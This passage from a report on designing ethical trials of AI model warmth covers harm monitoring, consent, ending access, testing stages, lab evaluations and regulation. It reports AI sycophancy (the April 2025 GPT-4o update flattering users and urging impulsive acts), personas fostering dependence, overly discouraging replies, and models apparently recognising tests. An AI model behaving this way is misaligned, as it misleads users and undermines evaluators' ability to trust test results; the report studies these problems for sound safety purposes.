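Comparing counts between groups is too slow a way to detect harm when events are rare. If warmth doubled a risk from 1% to 2%, the expected counts in groups of 1,000 would be 20 and 10, which give a z-score of only 1.8. A single suicide attempt or psychiatric admission should therefore prompt an immediate review, whichever group it occurs in.

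### Reading private conversations

Participants in the British trial were comfortable sharing personal thoughts, with an average rating of 68.2 out of 100. The gap in comfort between people who discussed their own lives and people who debated policy grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth. Conversation logs probably become more sensitive as a trial goes on, after participants have already agreed to let researchers read them.

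*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a tool for adding chatbots to online studies. The tool stores each message exactly as the participant typed it, so any personal details end up in the database, in exported files and with the company that provides the model. Participants may not expect their data to reach all these places, so the consent form should name each one.

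A program can do most of the scoring, so staff can read only the flagged conversations and the random sample. *Beyond Her* linked chats to survey answers through random identifiers instead of names. But complete anonymity would prevent staff from helping someone in danger, so one or two people outside the analysis team should hold the contact details and a written rule for using them. Conversations also contain secrets about friends and partners who never agreed to take part, which is a good reason to delete the raw text once the analysis is finished.

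### Debriefing

The British trial debriefed people every week. Those who discussed their own lives received National Health Service information pages, and those who debated policy received balanced news coverage. Both groups were equally divided among the warmth settings, so the different materials could not bias the comparison of those settings. However, the groups compared by topic also differed in the health information they received.

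At the end of the study, all participants received an explanation of its aims, material on human relationships with AI, a range of opinions on whether AI is conscious, and further reading. This debriefing matters because a month with the warm versions had made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. A short survey a month later would show whether the debriefing had changed their minds.

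A debriefing can also hurt, because someone who feels close to an assistant may learn that its affection came from a number in the researchers' software. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, the researchers prepared local support resources and learned to take extra care when asking about changes to the model. A warmth trial should offer attached participants a conversation with a staff member, not just a web page.

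### The end of access

Participants who become attached to an assistant are separated from it when the study ends. Khan and Blagrove complain that researchers often treat this ending as routine administration. Most of the evidence on such losses comes from cases where companies changed or withdrew their products.

In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports that a Harvard team led by Julian De Freitas classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two chatbot updates. Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the reportedly colder GPT-5 in August 2025. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also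 mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These figures describe posts rather than people, and upset users have more reason to write after an update, so the negative share can rise sharply even if most users hardly notice the change. De Freitas also expects people who post on Reddit to react more strongly than average. Mentioning depression is not a diagnosis, and both updates changed more than warmth. Still, the figures fit the earlier Replika research, which found sadder posts after the same update, and the reaction to the closure of Soulmate, another companion app, whose users held digital funerals.

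Losing access to a general-purpose assistant can distress users. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI removed it in August 2025. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reported crying all morning. OpenAI restored the model after protests, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found that users grieved as people do for a friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Lai's paper, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), also reports that users resented having to build a new rapport they had never agreed to. Wu found similar complaints in 61,846 posts, in which users valued the relationship but also questioned whether the replacement was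 adequate and the decision reasonable. Better treatment might therefore ease some of users' anger, even where it can't prevent their sadness.

How people understand an ending seems to affect how they respond to it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied about 800 posts about lost or altered companions. People who believed the change was reversible often kept trying to undo it, for instance by moving old conversations to another service. Those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure, though they may already have been more ready to leave.

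For a three-month trial, this evidence suggests the following schedule:

1. At enrolment, give participants the exact date when access will end.
2. Two weeks before that date, collect the main outcomes and then remind everyone. Sadness in the British trial rose mainly in the final week, so a reminder could affect the answers.
3. Over the last two weeks, reduce the chats from daily to every other day and then to two a week. Keep the persona the same, because a sudden cooling would be a loss in itself.
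4. Let participants choose the day of their last conversation and whether to say goodbye.
5. Then close access completely and say that it is permanent. An assistant that still answers in a different voice invites attempts to repair it.
6. Provide transcripts to those who ask, but don't encourage people to use them to rebuild the assistant elsewhere.
7. Contact everyone after a week and again after a month, including those who left early. Ask directly whether they miss the assistant, since people may be too embarrassed to mention grief for a program.

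The case for tapering rests mostly on common sense. A lab could test it by ending access gradually for half of each group and all at once for the other half, with equal notice. Some participants will ask to keep the assistant, and the team should decide beforehand what to tell them. For tests within a product, the simplest answer may be to let people keep the version they have. Khan and Blagrove argue for continuity rather than prohibition once a dependency is established.

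### Experiments on ordinary users

Companies can also test personas on customers who have agreed to the terms of service but not to a particular study. The best-known precedent is *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). In an experiment involving 689,003 people, Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for a week in January 2012. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

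Although the effect was tiny, many readers objected that the paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The journal published an expression of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked, had decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. Facebook later said it had been unprepared for the reaction, and it introduced an internal review of research.

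Defenders of such experiments reply that companies change their products anyway. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update because it had made the model too flattering. A randomised test on 1% of users would have spared everyone else, and measuring dependence might have revealed harms that complaints did not. In *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground* (2014), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues warned that condemning Facebook would lead companies to keep experimenting but stop publishing. Product tests can also include isolated people who would never volunteer for a study.

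However, users of a product can't refuse a test they don't know about, and nobody debriefs them afterwards. The company has a financial interest in what it measures and can keep an unwelcome result to itself. An experimenter who suspects that one version causes dependence is also in a different ethical position from a developer who releases it in good faith.

Because companies change personas anyway, a company can justify comparing two versions without recruiting volunteers if it would be willing to give either version to everyone. Testing an extreme persona built to find out how attached people can become requires volunteers. Even for ordinary versions, the company should announce that it runs such tests, let users opt out or switch back, and have outsiders review the plan. Measuring loneliness requires a questionnaire in any case, and that is a natural time to ask for consent.

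Research-ethics rules leave much of the responsibility for protecting participants to the company running the study. The main US regulations, known as the Common Rule, cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply them more widely. They define research as work designed to produce generalisable knowledge, so a privately funded test to choose between two personas usually falls outside them. Maryland, unusually, extends the federal rules to all research on people in the state. Where the Common Rule applies, a committee can waive consent only if the study meets several conditions. One is that the risk is minimal, which would be hard to show for a trial designed to detect dependence.

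In Britain, universities and public bodies have policies that require ethical review, but no general law requires a private company to seek it for a product test. Data-protection law still governs what the company does with the conversations. Khan and Blagrove add that no regulation requires a company to give notice before retiring an assistant or to keep an assistant's persona stable through updates.

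### Minors

The British trial admitted only adults, so its results may not apply to teenagers. Kirk and colleagues cite a report that put the use of AI companions among American teenagers as high as 70%. Evidence about teenagers is needed, but a randomised trial that exposed them to relationship-seeking personas would be hard to justify. Khan and Blagrove note that young children are still developing attachments to their caregivers and learning to regulate their emotions. They argue against deliberately separating children from an artificial companion and recommend observing interruptions that happen anyway.

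One such interruption came when Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat after a teenager's suicide. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". Researchers could have surveyed willing teenagers before and after the ban without causing the loss of access themselves. Researchers who do run experiments should randomise only changes likely to protect participants, such as shorter sessions or more encouragement to talk to a trusted adult.

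For a child to join a study, US federal rules generally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. Teenagers may talk to the assistant about their parents, so researchers should tell both the parents and the teenager at the start exactly what staff would pass on, such as a risk of suicide, and what they would keep private.

Product tests will include some minors whatever the company intends. If 5% of a million users are under 18 and an age check catches 90% of them, 5,000 will remain in the test. A company should therefore not test a persona on unscreened users unless it would be willing to let a 14-year-old talk to that persona for months.

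## How a lab could organise the tests and act on the results

In April 2025, OpenAI tested a GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who liked it, and then released it to everyone. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

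The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared the ratings and usage of people given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were the only evidence against the update, and the company launched it.

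In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's A/B test measured the wrong outcomes, so a larger one would not have helped. The model's flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise it over a weekend, but a persona that slowly made people dependent could earn the same good ratings and go unnoticed.

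OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when A/B results look good. A company can keep such a promise only if its tests can detect those problems.

### Four stages of testing

A lab can begin with cheap tests that put nobody at risk, and keep the slow ones for versions that pass.

| Stage | Rough size | Length | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
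| 1. Scripted and simulated conversations | 1,000 scripted cases and 500 long simulated conversations per version | Two weeks | Share of replies that encourage dependence or endorse an unwarranted view |
| 2. Trial with volunteers | 3,000 people in three groups | Eight weeks, with a follow-up at three months | Loneliness, counting only people as company |
| 3. Staged release with random defaults | 130,000 users per version | Three months | Loneliness among users who agree to a survey |
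| 4. Long-term comparison group | 25,000 volunteers, half of them on the earlier persona | A year or more | Loneliness and time spent with people |

In the first stage, a language model can play the lonely newcomer through fifty evenings of conversation in an afternoon. The lab can then see whether the assistant starts to discourage going to the sports club or approves of quitting the job. This stage would probably have caught the April update, because sycophancy is visible in the replies, but it can't show how anyone feels after reading them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal activity appears to distinguish tests from real use most of the time, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

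The volunteer trial compares warm, ordinary and detached versions, with the safeguards described in the previous section. If a fifth of participants leave and first and last loneliness scores correlate at 0.7, a trial of 3,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between two groups. Paying participants for ten minutes every weekday at the British trial's rate of £12 an hour would cost about £240,000, which is little for a large developer. The trial can show whether warmth changes loneliness, closeness to the assistant or control over use within a few months, but it will provide little evidence about people who never volunteer for research or small groups of very vulnerable users.

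In the third stage, the lab randomly assigns each user a default persona, and people use the product for their own reasons and as much as they like. If 5% of users answer a loneliness questionnaire, 130,000 users per version will provide 6,500 answers, enough to detect a difference of 0.05 SD. Users who feel close to a warm assistant may be more likely to respond, which could bias the comparison, so the lab should send the survey by email and compare response rates between versions. The lab should not count extra use as a success.

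For the fourth stage, the lab recruits volunteers for repeated surveys and randomly keeps half of them on the earlier persona while the others receive each new one. Both halves should get the same improvements in ability and safety, so the lab has to recreate the old persona on every new model. If half the volunteers stop answering within a year, about 12,500 will remain, again enough to detect 0.05 SD. This comparison measures the combined effect of the year's persona changes. Ten updates that each made people 0.01 SD lonelier would pass every separate test but add up to 0.10 SD. The lab would not know which update caused the effect, and the result would come too late to prevent the first release, but the lab could still use it to reverse the change and to check the forecasts it had made from its early measures.

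### What labs measure now

The release tests that OpenAI and Anthropic describe mostly belong to the first stage. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* defines the test of emotional reliance that the company introduced in October 2025. A language model checks each reply for anything that OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment forbids. The updated GPT-5 scored so close to the maximum that the test leaves little room to show further progress. Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, though they compared the new model with a different predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that they found 42% fewer undesired answers in difficult conversations about reliance. Across OpenAI's mental health tests, clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ about what a good reply is.

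OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes six tests for users under 18, including one for emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor on all six. OpenAI trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, and not to encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships at any age. The test cases are deliberately hard, and OpenAI warns that the scores do not measure how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

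OpenAI added a setting in December 2025 that lets ChatGPT users ask for more or less warmth. OpenAI would learn more about the setting's effect by inviting randomly chosen users to try it than by comparing users who chose different levels.

Anthropic has concentrated on sycophancy. In its 2026 study of personal guidance, users asked for advice on what to do in their own lives in about 6% of a million sampled conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of these conversations when users pushed back and 9% when they did not, and users pushed back most often about relationships. The team wrote training scenarios based on this pattern, then tested new models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Starting from such an opening makes it harder for a model to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships,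 although other changes between the two models may have contributed.

Less sycophancy can come with more coldness. In its June 2026 report on Sonnet 5, Anthropic found much less sycophancy but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A lab that tracked only sycophancy would have missed that increase. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also covered user wellbeing by testing how the model handles requests, and the results were mixed compared with Mythos 5.

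All these tests measure model behaviour. OpenAI's estimate of how many users are strongly attached comes closer to measuring the users themselves, but it relies on what they type to ChatGPT. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and it proposes interviewing people after Claude has given them guidance. Among the two companies' studies covered here, only OpenAI's 2025 trial with MIT surveyed people about their loneliness before and after, and it compared voices and topics rather than models being considered for release.

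In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Snap, xAI, OpenAI and Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI) to ask what steps, if any, they had taken to evaluate the safety of their chatbots as companions (Fortune, 2025). Meta, at least, has the experience to run long tests, since Facebook spent two years following users who did not have its clickbait filters.

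### Who holds the data and who may publish

A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to prefer a persona that people keep coming back to. It also owns the usage records, designs the tests and decides whether anyone else sees the results. Under pressure to launch, even a team acting in good faith will give more weight to a good satisfaction score than to a tester's unease, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

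Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the non-profit evaluator METR each designed their own study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could object only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, and the researchers may publish findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic has released the aggregate data from all three studies.

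Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes studies over which the company kept a good deal of control. It chose research groups it already knew, paid for the analyses and kept the raw conversations on its own servers. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only descriptions and counts of large groups of answers. Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of these descriptions in each study because they revealed ways around its safeguards. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because the wording had probably produced misleading answers. This arrangement protects users well, and a team at Imperial College London that spent two weeks trying to identify people from the released data failed. But outsiders can't check Claude's answers against the conversations.

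In the Oxford group's early findings, people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer. Cheerful users may draw warmer replies from Claude, so this doesn't show that warmth improved anyone's mood. Researchers could not follow up this finding in the pilot because each study drew a new random sample and nobody could trace the same person from one month to the next.

For a trial of warmth, a university team could instead hold the list of who received which persona, along with the questionnaire answers, while the company supplied usage figures under random identifiers. The team would register its plan in advance, including the rule for deciding what to release. The contract should set a publication date, perhaps six months after the last survey, and give the company a month to check for errors and breaches of privacy. Without a fixed date, results showing that a popular persona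 does nothing for loneliness are the most likely to go unpublished, because a company has much more reason to announce that warmth is harmless than that it doesn't help. Outsiders also need the data and code, because without them it is hard to tell why a paper's conclusions change between versions, as they did in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

Money is a smaller obstacle than access. Anthropic has offered $5 million for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, and grantees are to build tests that any developer can use. That amount would pay the participants in more than a dozen volunteer trials of the size suggested above.

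### A worked decision

Suppose a volunteer trial compares a warm default with the lab's ordinary one. Warmth raises satisfaction by 5 points out of 100 and distress at separation by 6. It changes wellbeing by 0.00 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the British results. People could cite the satisfaction result to support releasing the warm version or the distress result to oppose it, so the lab should set its rule for release before anyone sees the data.

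The rule might begin with a safety limit, under which no version can become the default if the interval for wellbeing allows an average fall of more than 0.05 SD. The warm version passes, though only just. With a limit of 0.03 SD, the lab would have to run a larger trial before going further. Among the versions that pass, the lab then picks the one with the highest score:

score = gain in satisfaction − k × gain in distress

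Here k is how many points of satisfaction the lab would give up to avoid one point of distress. Suppose the trial also included a softened version that raised satisfaction by 4 points and distress by 3. The lab could instead keep its ordinary default and offer warmth as a setting. If 20% of users turned it on and gained 12 points of satisfaction and 8 of distress, the average increases across all users would be 2.4 and 1.6. Keeping the ordinary version with no warm setting scores zero.

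| Option | k = 0.2 | k = 1 | k = 1.3 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the warm default | **3.8** | −1.0 | −2.8 | −7.0 |
| Soften it | 3.4 | **1.0** | 0.1 | −2.0 |
| Make warmth optional | 2.1 | 0.8 | **0.3** | −0.8 |
| Offer no warm version | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The same data therefore support four different decisions, depending on k. The lab should keep the warm default if k is below about 0.33, soften it if k is between 0.33 and 1.14, and make warmth optional if k is between 1.14 and 1.5. It should not offer warmth at all if k is above 1.5.

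The lab might also value user choice for its own sake. If it adds half a point for this, the optional version rises from 0.8 to 1.3 when k is 1 and overtakes the softened one. Without that half point, the gap between them is 0.2 points, which is smaller than the likely error in the estimates, so the rule should specify in advance which option wins a near-tie. Offering a choice does not remove the risk, because more than half of the people who tried three assistants in the sycophancy research chose the one that agreed with them.

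People who need comfort can tip the decision the other way. Suppose that a tenth of users have nobody to confide in, and that the warm default raises their satisfaction by 14 points and everyone else's by 4, which still averages 5. If the lab counts each of these isolated users five times, the weighted gain in satisfaction becomes

(0.1 × 5 × 14 + 0.9 × 4) ÷ (0.1 × 5 + 0.9) ≈ 7.6

With k at 1 and the same 6-point rise in distress for everyone, the warm default now scores 1.6. It beats the softened and optional versions if those affect isolated users the same way as everyone else. But isolated users may suffer more when they lose the assistant. If their distress rose by 16 points and everyone else's by 4.9, the weighted rise would be 8.9 and the score would fall to −1.3. Giving extra weight to people who need comfort favours warmth only if warmth comforts them more than it makes them dependent,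 and the lab can't know that unless it recruits enough of them.

A lab should give the softened version its own group in the trial, because its effects may not fall halfway between those of the other two versions. In the British trial, people became most attached to the moderately warm assistant, so softening an extreme persona could increase distress.

No experiment can determine k, but failed attempts to cut down on use deserve a much larger weight than sadness at parting. The people who set the weights should include some who gain nothing from higher engagement, such as users and outside clinicians. The lab should publish the weights with the plan.

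### What the law requires

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general assistant that remembers its users and acts as their friend may well be covered. Companies must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and must remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

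From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow when users express suicidal thoughts. The law doesn't require companies to find out whether their chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent. The reports may contain only the items the law lists, so a company that measured loneliness would have to publish the results elsewhere. Other states have also acted, mostly to protect minors. By June 2026, at least seven had restricted how chatbots interact with them, according to MLex (2026).

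The FTC's inquiry requires the companies it contacted to provide information, but not to run new tests. The agency had not yet published its report in June 2026, when chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested that the report could give lawmakers evidence in a debate that has relied on anecdotes (Miller and Swift, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, 2026). The agency has since opened a broader investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others over potential risks from AI (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026).

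China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They apply to services that simulate a personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not to work assistants or question-answering tools that do not provide such interaction. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not pander excessively to users, induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships or design a service to replace social contact. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display reminders that the user is talking to AI.

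Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, after significant technical changes, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers matters such as how long people use the service, how old they are and how the provider responds to emergencies. Latham & Watkins' list of what it must contain does not include loneliness or wellbeing over time. So a provider has to recognise dependence in individual users, but apparently doesn't have to test whether its persona causes it. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), so the authorities' power to halt a service is the stronger deterrent.

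Other Chinese rules, issued in March 2026, require expert review of some high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, which could include a trial of an assistant's warmth. The July rules also require a provider to notify users before closing a service, where possible. This requirement is an exception to Khan and Blagrove's observation that no regulation requires such notice, but as summarised, it does not apply when a company keeps the service running and changes only the persona.
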